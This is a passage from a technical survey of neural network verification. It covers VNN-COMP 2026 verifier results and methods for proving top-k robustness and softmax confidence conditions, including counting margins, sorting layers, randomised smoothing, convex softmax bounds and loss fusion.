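| α,β-CROWN, Bright, NeuralSAT, Vibecheck | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

Most entrants found counterexamples easily, but they differed sharply in their ability to prove that none exist. NNV found all 50 counterexamples but completed no proofs, although it can fall back on an exact analysis. The time limit was about 100 seconds per instance.

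SuperSimple's 31 proofs are surprising for a verifier that never splits. Some formulas may contain clauses that reduce to a single variable, which bounds can refute. Rounding could also explain the proofs, because the exact lower bound on the second output is 0 and a tiny numerical error could make it positive and produce a "proof". The same error would produce false proofs for satisfiable formulas. SuperSimple received 14 penalties, but the penalty column combines false proofs with invalid counterexamples. The 31 proofs are therefore weak evidence that bounds alone can handle compiled logic.

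A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables is modest in size, so four perfect scores do not show that the problem has become easy. α,β-CROWN can also pass smaller networks to a mixed integer solver, so its result may not come from splitting combined with linear bounds.

Verification can also be hard when any condition that holds does so by a wide margin. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) encodes each clause of a logical formula with four ReLUs, which add ⅓ to a single output if the clause is true and nothing if it is false. It starts from formulas that either have a satisfying assignment or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment. With m clauses, the condition "the output stays below m/3" either fails or holds by at least m/30, a tenth of the threshold. Deciding which is NP-hard, because telling the two kinds of formula apart is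 NP-hard.

The same formulas could be encoded entirely in the appended layers. If a network passes its inputs through unchanged, a user can append the clauses as a condition and get the same verification problem.

### Results across VNN-COMP 2026

SuperSimple's developer, Konstantin Kaulen, built it to show how much of the competition simple methods can solve. It uses CROWN with optimised slopes but never splits, so comparing it with the leading verifiers gives a rough idea of what splitting adds. The regular track had 3,373 instances:

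| Verifier | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple found only 27% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. Its total in the "solved" column is about half of α,β-CROWN's because that column also counts counterexamples, which can be found without bounds, and SuperSimple found 85% as many of those. SafeNLP, a sentence classification benchmark, supplied 823 of SuperSimple's 1,551 results.

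The proof totals also combine very different conditions and networks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalBeWare (malware images) | 150 | 121 | 120 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 54 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 418 | 161 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 96 | 28 |
| Yolo | 72 | 66 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 0 |

Splitting adds almost nothing on MalBeWare. It seems to add everything on CIFAR-100, but the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that benchmark, had removed the images that plain CROWN can verify. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU and SuperSimple ran on a machine without one, so some of SuperSimple's failures may be timeouts that faster hardware would have avoided.

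Of these benchmarks, ReluSplitter comes closest to testing whether splitting can make up for an unfavourable encoding. It uses existing networks, rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, 96 of them by proof. The rewritten instances had three times the usual time limit, so the extra ReLUs may still have slowed verification.

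Yolo has the OR-of-ANDs condition from the previous section, and none of its confirmed results is a counterexample. The gap between 8 and 66 proofs suggests that splitting matters a great deal on Yolo. The gap doesn't show whether the verifier recovered precision lost in the condition or in the network, because splitting acts on both.

A verifier can run out of time on the network alone. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, 2,994 runs ended without an answer, including 14% of the runs on the worst of the six networks.

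## How are top-k conditions verified?

Image classifiers with many classes often count as correct if the right class is among their five highest-scoring ones, because several classes may fit the same image. A user may want to prove that no small change to an image pushes the right class, t, out of the top k. This holds if, for every input in the region being verified, fewer than k other classes score at least as high as t.

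The other classes are called rivals, and the lead of rival i over t is dᵢ = yᵢ − y_t. A lead is a margin with its sign reversed, so it is negative when t is ahead. The condition requires the k-th largest lead to be negative throughout the region. The small examples with leads below, including their arithmetic, do not come from published papers.

A violation needs k rivals that all score at least as high as t at the same input. The violation condition is therefore an OR over all sets of k rivals, with an AND inside each set. There are 36 such sets for 10 classes and k = 2, and 71,523,144 for 100 classes and k = 5.

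Negating this gives an AND of ORs, with one OR for each set of k rivals, requiring at least one rival in the set to be behind t. With 36 sets, the verifier can prove each OR separately by appending a maximum to the network and optimising its slopes. With 71 million sets, it needs a shorter test, but any of the shorter tests can fail to prove a condition that holds.

### Counting certified margins

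The test that takes the least computation uses only the K − 1 margin rows of the specification matrix, which give an upper bound on each other class's lead over t. If fewer than k of these bounds are zero or positive, t stays in the top k. This takes no more computation than an ordinary robustness check, which is the case k = 1.

Counting works only if the same rivals stay behind t at every input. Suppose that k = 2, that x ranges from −1 to 1, and that two rivals have the leads

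d₁ = x − 0.1 and d₂ = −x − 0.1.

Rival 1's score reaches t's only when x is at least 0.1, and rival 2's only when x is at most −0.1. They never both score above t at the same x, so t is always in the top two. But each rival's lead over t reaches 0.9 at one end of the region, so the verifier counts both as possibly scoring above t, and the proof fails. Tighter bounds on the rows would not help, because 0.9 is the true maximum of both. Splitting the region at x = 0 would help because, in each half, one of the rivals stays at least 0.1 below t.

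### Adding the leads together

The sum d₁ + d₂ is −0.2 for every x. If y₁ and y₂ were both at least y_t, the sum would be at least zero, so at least one of them must be below y_t. One extra row is therefore enough to prove the condition. With the outputs in the order y_t, y₁, y₂, the row is (2, −1, −1), and merging it into the last layer gives a lower bound of 0.2.

With more than k rivals, the test is whether the sum of the k largest leads over t stays negative. If it does, t is in the top k, because the k-th largest lead is the smallest of the k and cannot exceed their average. The test can also fail when t is in the top k. For k = 2, if one rival is 0.9 ahead of t and the next is 0.2 behind, t is in second place, but the two leads add up to 0.7.

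Listing every possible sum would take as many rows as there are sets. A shorter formula avoids the list. For any constant τ,

sum of the k largest leads ≤ kτ + Σ ReLU(dᵢ − τ),

where Σ runs over all rivals. This holds because each of the k largest leads is at most τ + ReLU(dᵢ − τ), and the remaining terms are never negative. The appended layer needs only K − 1 ReLUs, but the result depends on τ. In the example, the right-hand side reaches 0.9 if τ = 0 and is exactly −0.2 if τ = −1.1. The ReLUs also have positive coefficients, so an upper bound on the sum uses their rigid upper lines whenever they are unstable.

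Counting and adding work better together. If the margin rows prove that a rival is behind t everywhere, that rival cannot take part in a violation, so the user can drop it. If this rules out 91 of 99 rivals and k is 5, the remaining eight form 56 sets of five. A verifier can then check one sum per set, or a maximum where a plain sum is too crude.

### A layer that finds the k-th largest lead

Sorting expresses the condition exactly without listing sets. A sorting layer compares values two at a time, using one ReLU to compute both the larger and the smaller. The first pass through the leads moves the largest to the end, the second moves the next largest to the place before it, and so on. For 99 rivals and k = 5, this takes 480 comparisons.

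In the example with two rivals, the second-largest lead is the minimum of the two leads. The upper bound on a minimum, like the lower bound on an appended OR, is a weighted average with adjustable weights. Equal weights give an upper bound of −0.1, which is the true maximum.

A third rival makes the layer less precise. Let d₃ = z − 0.7, where z ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 independently of x, so rival 3 is always at least 0.2 behind. The second-largest lead is now

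max(min(d₁, d₂), min(max(d₁, d₂), d₃)).

The larger of d₁ and d₂ is never below −0.1, so the second minimum is just d₃. The outer maximum compares a value in [−1.1, −0.1] with one in [−1.2, −0.2], and an upper bound on a maximum uses the rigid line. This adds a penalty of 0.495, and the bound rises to 0.35. The table gives the upper bound from each test, which has to be negative for a proof:

| Test | Two rivals | Three rivals |
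|---|---|---|
| Counting (second-largest upper bound) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Largest sum of two leads | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Second-largest lead, built from ReLUs | −0.1 | 0.35 |
| Every pair separately, with optimised weights | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last test succeeds because the weights can differ between pairs. It averages the leads for rivals 1 and 2, and puts all the weight on rival 3 in any pair that includes it. Dropping rival 3 first and then adding the other two leads would also succeed.

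A developer could instead add "k-th largest" to a verifier as a single operation. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on that verifier, bound propagation can handle any nonlinear operation that has an efficiently computable linear relaxation. To improve on counting, the relaxation would have to be tighter than interval bounds, because the tightest interval upper bound on the k-th largest lead is the k-th largest of the individual upper bounds, which is negative exactly when counting succeeds.

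### Lipschitz bounds

Published work on certified top-k predictions mostly uses other methods. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change as its input moves. Let L_ji be such a limit for the difference between the logits of classes j and i. If the logit of class j exceeds that of class i by more than εL_ji at the centre of a ball of radius ε, it stays larger throughout the ball.

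Their condition, relaxed top-K robustness, differs from the one above. For at least one k no greater than K, the set of the k highest classes must be the same at every input in the ball. To test one value of k, they pair each class inside the set with each class outside it, subtract εL_ji from the difference between the two logits, and keep the smallest result. The largest of these results over all k up to K is m. They then add one output to the network, whose score is the highest logit minus m. This output wins when m is negative, and the network then rejects the input as uncertified. Certification therefore takes a single forward pass, and training can encourage the network to pass the test.

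The two-rival example shows how this condition differs from "t is in the top k". At x = 1 the top two are t and rival 1, and at x = −1 they are t and rival 2. Class t always stays in the top two, but the set changes, so relaxed top-2 robustness fails. Leino and Fredrikson prefer a condition on the set because nobody knows the right class of a new image when the classifier is in use. A user who verifies labelled test images knows the right class, so they can check the weaker condition that t is in the top k.

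Leino and Fredrikson tested a variant on aircraft advisories like those of ACAS Xu. The certified set could contain at most two neighbouring advisories, such as "left" and "hard left". They trained a network on synthetic data labelled by a public ACAS Xu network and used a radius of 0.01. The network classified 74.9% of points correctly with a certificate and rejected 19.5%. An earlier formal method by Gopinath and others took an average of 7.6 hours per certified point and timed out after 12 hours on 16% of its points. The rates are not directly comparable, because that method searched for the largest safe radius around each point on a different network.

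### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the original network with a new classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and ranks the classes by how often the network picks them. A small change to the image can shift these frequencies only by a limited amount. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) derived the first certified radius of this kind for top-k predictions, using Gaussian noise and measuring changes to the image in the ℓ2 norm.

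*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020), by members of the same group, adapts the approach to attacks that change a few pixels arbitrarily. The method keeps a random selection of pixels and blanks out the rest. If q is the probability that the selection includes a changed pixel, an attack can lower the probability of class t by at most q and raise the combined probability of any group of rival classes by at most q.

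Bounding the rivals' combined probability helps for the same reason as summing the leads. Suppose that the network picks t with probability 0.4 and each of two rivals with probability 0.3, and that k = 2. Bounding one rival alone requires 0.4 − q > 0.3 + q, so q must be below 0.05. But t leaves the top two only if both rivals reach its probability, and the lower of their probabilities is at most their average. The requirement becomes 0.4 − q > (0.6 + q)/2, which allows q up to about 0.067. Both methods try such averages over one to k rivals and keep the best one. Jia and colleagues say that an earlier top-1 method doesn't extend easily to top-k because it bounds each class independently.

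Both papers report results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images whose right class provably stays in the top k:

| Dataset | Allowed change | Top 1 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance below 0.5 | 45.2% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 distance below 0.5 | 46.6% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | any 5 pixels | 63.6% | 78.0% |
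| ImageNet | any 5 pixels | 60.8% | 69.2% |

Certified top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 62.8% for ℓ2 changes. Converting the ℓ2 guarantee into one for changes to five pixels gave a certified top-3 accuracy of only 9.0%, so certified accuracy depends heavily on the form of the attack.

These networks are large by the standards of formal verification, but the guarantee is weaker. It is statistical, based on 100,000 random copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. It also applies to the smoothed classifier, so it does not show that the original network keeps t in its top k.

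### Votes against patch attacks

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can change every pixel inside one small patch. Its defence, CostCert, makes copies of an image with different parts hidden, classifies each copy, and counts the answers as votes. A patch that overlaps at most Δ copies can change at most Δ votes.

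Earlier defences compared t with each rival separately, each time assuming that the rival received all Δ votes the attacker controls. With 1,000 classes, this in effect gives the attacker 999Δ votes. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, 17 copies yield nine votes for Panda, four for Dog and four for Cat, and a patch controls three of the Panda votes. Panda has six safe votes, while Dog and Cat could each reach seven when considered separately. The pairwise test can therefore only certify that Panda is in the top three, which is trivial with three classes. CostCert instead adds up the extra votes both rivals would need to draw level with Panda. Each needs two, and the attacker has only three of the four required, so Panda stays in the top two.

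CostCert sorts rivals by their number of safe votes to find the set that needs the fewest extra votes, so it doesn't have to list sets or ways of dividing the votes. Rivals that are already ahead count towards the k places without needing extra votes. Unlike in a plain sum of leads, their lead doesn't cancel another rival's deficit.

On ImageNet, CostCert performed much better than PatchGuard, an earlier defence that compares classes in pairs. With patches 16 pixels wide, the smallest k PatchGuard could certify averaged 199. With patches 96 pixels wide, it could certify nothing below k = 1,000, which guarantees nothing because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. CostCert still had a certified accuracy of up to 57.3% at that size. Like smoothing, CostCert certifies the voting system rather than the network inside it.

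### Bound propagation

Hardly any published work applies bound-propagation verifiers to top-k conditions. Leino and Fredrikson wrote in 2021 that it was "not immediately clear" how to achieve relaxed top-K robustness with such methods, and they expected it to need several propagations. Zhou and colleagues did not use interval bound propagation for patch attacks because it can only certify low-resolution images. No published experiment seems to compare counting, sums and sorting layers on the same networks.

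Even relaxed top-K robustness can be expressed for verification without appended ReLUs. For a fixed k, it is an AND of margins between the classes inside the set and those outside it. The same k has to work for the whole region, so each k can be checked separately without loss. With 100 classes and K = 5, this takes 485 different margin rows, compared with 99 for ordinary robustness, and they all fit in a single specification matrix. "Class t stays in the top five" is harder to check because different rivals may overtake t at different inputs. None of these studies measured how often this happens on real networks, which would determine whether counting rivals is good enough.

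## How are softmax confidence thresholds verified?

A classifier's confidence in a class is the probability that softmax assigns to it. A user may want to prove that a network stays at least 90% confident in the right answer, or that it never becomes 90% confident about an image of pure noise. Both conditions depend on the margins between the logits as well as their ranking, because the highest-scoring of ten classes can have a probability of only 0.11. The numerical examples below do not come from published papers unless one is named.

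### The exact condition

Softmax gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σ exp(yⱼ),

where the sum runs over all K classes. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by exp(yᵢ) gives

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(dⱼ)),

where dⱼ = yⱼ − yᵢ is the lead of rival j over class i and the sum now runs over the K − 1 rivals. So pᵢ is at least τ exactly when

Σ exp(dⱼ) ≤ (1 − τ)/τ.

For τ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1/9. Three appended layers can express this condition. An affine layer computes the leads, the next layer applies the exponential to each lead, and a final affine layer returns g = (1 − τ)/τ − Σ exp(dⱼ). These layers avoid the division in softmax, so the verifier only has to relax the exponentials. However, many complete verifiers don't support exponentials because they accept only piecewise-linear operations.

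### Two linear tests

A user whose verifier accepts only a specification matrix can bracket the condition with margins. If class i beats every rival by at least m, each exponential is at most exp(−m) and their sum is at most (K − 1)exp(−m). The confidence is therefore at least τ whenever every margin is at least

ln((K − 1)τ/(1 − τ)).

In the other direction, exponentials are never negative, so no single one may exceed (1 − τ)/τ. If the confidence is at least τ, every margin must therefore be at least

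ln(τ/(1 − τ)).

| Classes K | Threshold τ | Margins that are sufficient | Margins that are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 4.39 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 6.79 | 4.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 9.10 | 2.20 |

With ten classes and τ = 0.9, proving that every margin stays above 4.39 proves the condition, and finding an input with a margin below 2.20 refutes it. If the smallest margin lies between these thresholds, the tests are inconclusive. The gap between the thresholds is ln(K − 1) for every τ, so it disappears for two classes and grows slowly as the number of classes increases.

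The sufficient test is stricter than it needs to be, because it treats all rivals as if they were equally close. A verifier that has computed a lower bound mⱼ on each margin can insert these numbers into the formula for softmax and conclude that

pᵢ ≥ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ)).

Suppose one of nine rival classes has a margin bound of 2.5 and the other eight have bounds of 6. The single cut-off test fails because 2.5 is less than 4.39, but the formula gives a confidence of at least 0.908 and requires no further verifier runs.

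### Subtract first, then exponentiate

The layers have to subtract the logits before they apply the exponential. Take a network with one varying quantity s between −1 and 1 and three logits:

y₁ = 5 + 2s, y₂ = y₃ = 2.5 + 2s.

Class 1 leads both rivals by 2.5 for every s, so its confidence is always 1/(1 + 2exp(−2.5)) = 0.859.

A verifier that bounds the logits separately finds y₁ in [3, 7] and y₂ and y₃ in [0.5, 4.5]. The worst case is y₁ = 3 with y₂ = y₃ = 4.5, which gives a guaranteed confidence of 0.100. If the verifier also bounds the numerator and denominator of softmax separately, it divides exp(3) by exp(7) + 2exp(4.5), and the guaranteed confidence falls to 0.016. If the leads are computed before bounding and merged into the last layer, 2s cancels and the guaranteed confidence is 0.859.

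The figure of 0.100 in the example is already the exact minimum for the given score intervals, so a better treatment of softmax would not improve it. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) shows how to find the exact minimum of any linear combination of softmax outputs when each score has its own interval. The minimum lies at a corner of the box of intervals, because the combination either only rises or only falls as one score increases and the others stay fixed. As *Vertex-Softmax* points out, a tighter result needs information that separate intervals discard, such as correlations between the scores.

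### Relaxing the exponentials

The exponential curves upwards, so its best linear upper bound over an interval [l, u] is the chord, the straight line through its endpoints. Any tangent is a valid lower bound. To prove that the confidence is at least τ, the verifier needs an upper bound on Σ exp(dⱼ), so it has to use the chords, which it cannot adjust because the intervals determine them. An appended AND has the same difficulty, because the interval of a ReLU also determines its upper line.

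Unlike an AND built from ReLUs, the exponential layer never gives a worse bound than separate rows if both use the same intervals for the leads. This is because the chord for each rival never rises above exp(u), the value that separate rows would use for that rival.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ range independently from −1 to 1 and let two rivals have the leads

d₁ = −3 + x₁ + x₂ and d₂ = −3 + x₁ − x₂.

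Both leads range from −5 to −1, but they cannot both be −1 for the same input, because one requires x₂ = 1 and the other requires x₂ = −1.

| Method | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|
| Separate margin rows, inserted into softmax | 0.576 |
| Appended exponentials with chords | 0.643 |
| True minimum | 0.705 |

With chords, the two x₂ terms cancel in the sum, so a verifier can prove a threshold of 0.6 with the appended layers but not with separate rows. The gap up to 0.705 remains because the chord lies well above the curve in the middle of the interval. A verifier that splits general nonlinear operations, such as GenBaB, can narrow the gap by dividing the interval.

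To prove instead that the confidence stays below τ, the verifier needs a lower bound on the sum, so it can use tangents at any points on the curve. Let the leads of two rivals be x and −x, with x between −2 and 2. Interval bounds include the case where both leads are −2, so they only show that the confidence is at most 0.787. Tangents at zero give (1 + x) + (1 − x) = 2 as a lower bound on the sum, which limits the confidence to 1/3, its true maximum.

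### Convex bounds on softmax itself

For a threshold on one class, the layers described above remove softmax from the problem. This doesn't work for other conditions, such as conditions on the average of several networks' probabilities. Softmax also appears in the middle of transformers, where attention layers use it to weight different parts of the input.

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) derives lower bounds on the softmax probability pᵢ that are convex functions of the logits, and upper bounds that are concave. Together these enclose a convex set, which standard solvers can optimise over efficiently.

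One pair of bounds starts from pᵢ = 1/S, where S = 1 + Σ exp(dⱼ). Two earlier groups, Shi and others and Bonaert and others, had replaced both the exponentials and the reciprocal with straight lines. Wei and colleagues keep the original curve wherever it already bends the right way. For the lower bound, they replace only the exponentials with their chords. Writing S̄ for the resulting sum, which is linear in the logits and never smaller than S, they get

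pᵢ ≥ 1/S̄.

For the upper bound, they keep S and replace only the reciprocal with its chord. If p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest probabilities that the intervals for the leads allow, then

pᵢ ≤ p_min + p_max − p_min · p_max · S.

These exponential-reciprocal bounds are provably at least as tight as the linear ones. The linear lower bound is a tangent to the curve 1/S̄, so it lies below the curve, which is convex. The linear upper bound is looser because it replaces S with tangents, which lie below S, and starts the chord of the reciprocal at a value smaller than any S can take. Both changes raise the bound.

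The other pair of bounds starts from pᵢ = exp(−ln S). The function ln S, known as log-sum-exp, is convex in the logits, so the upper bound keeps it and replaces only the outer exponential with its chord. This upper bound is always at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one. Both are weighted averages of p_min and p_max. In the exponential-reciprocal bound, the weight on p_min is the fraction of the way S has moved from its smallest to its largest value. The log-sum-exp bound uses the same fraction computed from ln S. Because the logarithm is concave, this second fraction is never smaller, so the log-sum-exp bound puts at least as much weight on p_min and is never higher.

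For the lower bound, neither approach is always better once there are more than two classes. The basic log-sum-exp version divides exp(yᵢ) by a sum of chords, one for each logit instead of one for each lead. Logits often have narrower intervals than leads, but bounding them separately loses the cancellation between them. In the example where the confidence is always 0.859, this bound falls to 0.16 near s = −0.54. A variant first subtracts the logit with the highest midpoint from all the others. In this example that logit is y₁, so the variant coincides with the exponential-reciprocal bound and gives 0.859.

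The advice for a single threshold stays the same. Since 1/S̄ ≥ τ is equivalent to S̄ ≤ 1/τ, the exponential-reciprocal lower bound proves a threshold exactly when the chords in the appended layers do.

### Ensembles and transformers

Wei and colleagues tested the curved bounds on ensembles of five networks whose probabilities are averaged to get better estimates of uncertainty. They measured quality by the negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the average probability given to the right class, so a lower score is better. For the first 100 test images in each dataset, they computed an upper bound on the worst score that pixel changes of up to 4/256 could cause, and then took the mean:

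| Dataset | Score without changes | Linear bounds | Exponential-reciprocal lower, log-sum-exp upper | Log-sum-exp for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.105 | 0.726 | 0.697 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.538 | 3.087 | 2.940 | 3.013 |

The improvement over the linear bounds is about 5% in both cases, but the computation took about 92 seconds per image instead of 11 on MNIST, and 95 instead of 20 on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues used a general-purpose solver, and they treat these times only as a sign that the problems are tractable.

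The gains were larger for networks with attention layers. CROWN needs linear bounds, so for these networks each curved bound is replaced with its tangent plane at the midpoint of the logits' intervals. The table shows the percentage of test inputs proved robust. MNIST pixels could change by up to 5/256, and for the film-review sentiment classifier, each number in the encoded sentence could change by up to 0.1.

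| Network | Earlier linear bounds | Exponential-reciprocal | Log-sum-exp | Log-sum-exp variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 67.8 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 81.2 |
| MNIST, medium | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| MNIST, large | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Sentiment | 45.0 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 46.8 |

All four methods use linear bounds but construct them differently. The earlier method replaces every step of softmax with straight lines, and the errors accumulate. The new bounds compose the curved steps first and linearise once. This difference mattered far more on the image networks than on the sentiment classifier. No method was best for every input. Across all the MNIST tests, the log-sum-exp variant proved 2,572 of 4,500 cases, and the four methods together proved 2,628.

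### Confidence as an assumption

A confidence threshold can also limit which inputs a condition applies to. Ordinary robustness concerns only the inputs near one chosen input. Global robustness would require any two nearby inputs to get the same class, which is impossible for a network that uses more than one class, because some nearby inputs lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires the same class only if the network's confidence at one of the two inputs exceeds a threshold κ. Its fairness condition likewise requires that two people who differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and hardly at all otherwise get the same class if the network is confident about one of them.

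Both conditions compare two runs of a network, so the verifier works on two copies of it. The verifier that Athavale and colleagues extended, Marabou, handles only piecewise-linear operations reliably, which ruled out softmax. They began by writing the probability as

pᵢ = σ(yᵢ − ln Σ exp(yⱼ)),

where σ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)) is the sigmoid function and the sum runs over the rivals. The logarithm of the sum lies between the largest rival logit and that logit plus ln(K − 1). If m is the smallest margin of class i, it follows that

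σ(m − ln(K − 1)) ≤ pᵢ ≤ σ(m).

The paper has a plus sign before ln(K − 1) in the lower bound, but its error formula requires a minus. Setting each bound equal to τ and solving for m gives the two linear tests above. Athavale and colleagues instead approximated the sigmoid with 35 straight segments, accurate to within 0.005, and combined them using minima and maxima because Marabou has no conditional operator.

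The largest gap between the two sides, when class i has the highest logit, is

(K − 2)/(√(K − 1) + 1)²,

to which they add twice the error of the segments. Leaving that addition aside, the gap is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To prove a condition for confidence above κ, they check it for a threshold lowered by this amount. Their soundness proof also requires the approximate confidence to be above ½. With ten classes, lowering any κ by 0.5 takes it to ½ or less, so the guarantee no longer covers the lowered threshold. They give two to five outputs as the practical limit.

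The experiments used four networks with up to 50 neurons, trained on data about loan applicants, incomes, law students and criminal defendants. The loan applicant network was globally robust for confidence above 0.75, and the search found counterexamples below 0.7. It was also fair with respect to gender and age for confidence above 0.5. The other three networks were globally robust for confidence above 0.5, and their proofs took 50 seconds or less.

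COMPAS, the dataset on defendants, was a harder case, with a network that has three outputs. When the sensitive attribute was ethnicity, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.99, and took 171 minutes to find a proof at 0.999. Running the network on a reported counterexample gave a real confidence of 0.969. Athavale and colleagues conclude that the network is fair above 0.999, unfair below 0.969, and undecided in between.

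Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs can hold trivially, because a network that is never confident satisfies the condition for every pair of inputs. A proof at a threshold of 0.999 also does not cover defendants for whom the network is only 99% sure.

### A tighter assumption

The approximation error of 0.17 is the maximum over all margins and occurs when the true confidence is about 0.5. At high confidence the two sides of the inequality are nearly equal, so subtracting 0.17 from a threshold of 0.999 wastes a lot of precision.

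When confidence is an assumption, a sound encoding must include every confident input, but it may include others. Using the necessary margin satisfies this requirement. With three classes, a confidence above 0.999 implies that every margin is above ln(999) ≈ 6.91. Any input with such margins has a confidence of at least 0.998, so the encoding includes hardly any extra inputs. The alternative of lowering the threshold to 0.828 and using the lower bound on softmax includes every input with margins above about 2.26.

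In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use the margin ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for a confidence threshold δ. They describe their linear approximation of softmax as simpler than that of Athavale and colleagues, and they prove it is always more precise.

Teuber and colleagues use confidence thresholds in equivalence checking. A network that has been pruned, meaning that some of its weights were removed to make it smaller, should still classify inputs as the original did. They prove that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete, and so as hard as ordinary verification. They therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. Their tool, VeryDiff, bounds the values of each network at every layer, as well as the difference between the two networks.

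Bounding the difference between the networks did not help prove plain agreement, because near a decision boundary even a tiny difference can change the class. A confidence threshold removes this obstacle. For δ = 0.9, every margin in the original network is at least 2.20, so proving that the pruned network's margins differ from the original ones by less than 2.20 also proves that the class stays the same.

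On this condition, VeryDiff proved 327% more queries than α,β-CROWN. That figure is for the whole tool, including its method of bounding differences, so we can't tell from it how much the better treatment of softmax contributed.

### Loss fusion

Training for robustness leads to the same sum of exponentials. The usual training loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −ln p_y, where y is the right class. By the formula for softmax, this equals

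ln(1 + Σ exp(dⱼ)) = ln S.

The confidence is therefore at least τ exactly when the loss is at most −ln τ. The goal of robust training is to reduce the largest loss that any allowed change to the input can cause, and this requires an upper bound on that loss for every batch of images.

Earlier methods computed a lower bound on each of the K − 1 margins and put these bounds into the loss. Loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues introduced with auto_LiRPA, appends the computation of S to the network and bounds that single number. The backward pass then starts from one row, so the computation it needs no longer grows in proportion to K.

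Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is at least as tight as the bound from separate margins if both use the same intervals for the margins. This is because, as explained earlier for the exponential layer, the chord never rises above the value at the upper end of the interval. In practice the intervals differ. Loss fusion treats the margins as intermediate values and gets their intervals from interval propagation, while the older method computes them with a tighter backward pass. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the fused bound is at least as tight during training.

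Even with CIFAR-10's ten classes, loss fusion cut the time and memory needed to train ResNeXt by more than half, to 55.84 seconds per pass over the training data and 18.58 gigabytes. It also made it possible to train the two networks that had run out of memory without it. On Tiny ImageNet, robust training with loss fusion took 2.9 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. Without loss fusion, robust training could run on that dataset only with tiny batches. When each method used the largest batch that fit in memory, one pass with ResNeXt took 5,581 seconds without loss fusion and 119 seconds with it.

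Loss fusion also made training with linear bounds possible on 1,000 classes. Xu and colleagues used a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and allowed each pixel to change by 1/255. Their network's verified error, the share of test images not proven to be classified correctly, was 91.27%, compared with 93.87% for the interval-trained network of Gowal and colleagues. Part of this difference may come from the networks themselves, because the comparison figure is a previously published result. On Tiny ImageNet, where Xu and colleagues trained the same four networks both ways, loss fusion lowered the verified error by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points.

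The final checks used interval bounds, so these results show that loss fusion helps with training but don't measure how well it verifies a finished network. Loss fusion would be stricter than necessary as a test of robustness. An upper bound below 2 on S proves that the right class has a probability above ½ and is therefore the predicted class, but with 1,000 classes the predicted class can have a far lower probability. For a confidence threshold, bounding S tests exactly the required condition, and a verifier can do this with one backward pass from the output instead of 999.

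## How are physical, control and other nonlinear conditions verified?

A softmax threshold needs only one curved function, the exponential. Engineering conditions often need sines, squares and products, and many involve the network's input as well as its output. Users can still append these conditions to the network as extra layers. The small numerical examples below are not from published papers.

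### Power flow

Grid operators must decide how much each generator should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. AC optimal power flow is this problem with the full equations for alternating current. Solving it takes a lot of computation, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the loads on the grid. A prediction may violate the laws of physics or overload a line.

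The benchmark ml4acopf checks such predictions with a network in two parts. The first part predicts the solution and contains only affine layers and ReLUs. The second part computes how far the prediction breaks four kinds of constraint:

- the power at each node has to balance
- the flow on each line has to stay within its thermal limits
- each generator has to stay within its output range
- each voltage has to stay within its range.

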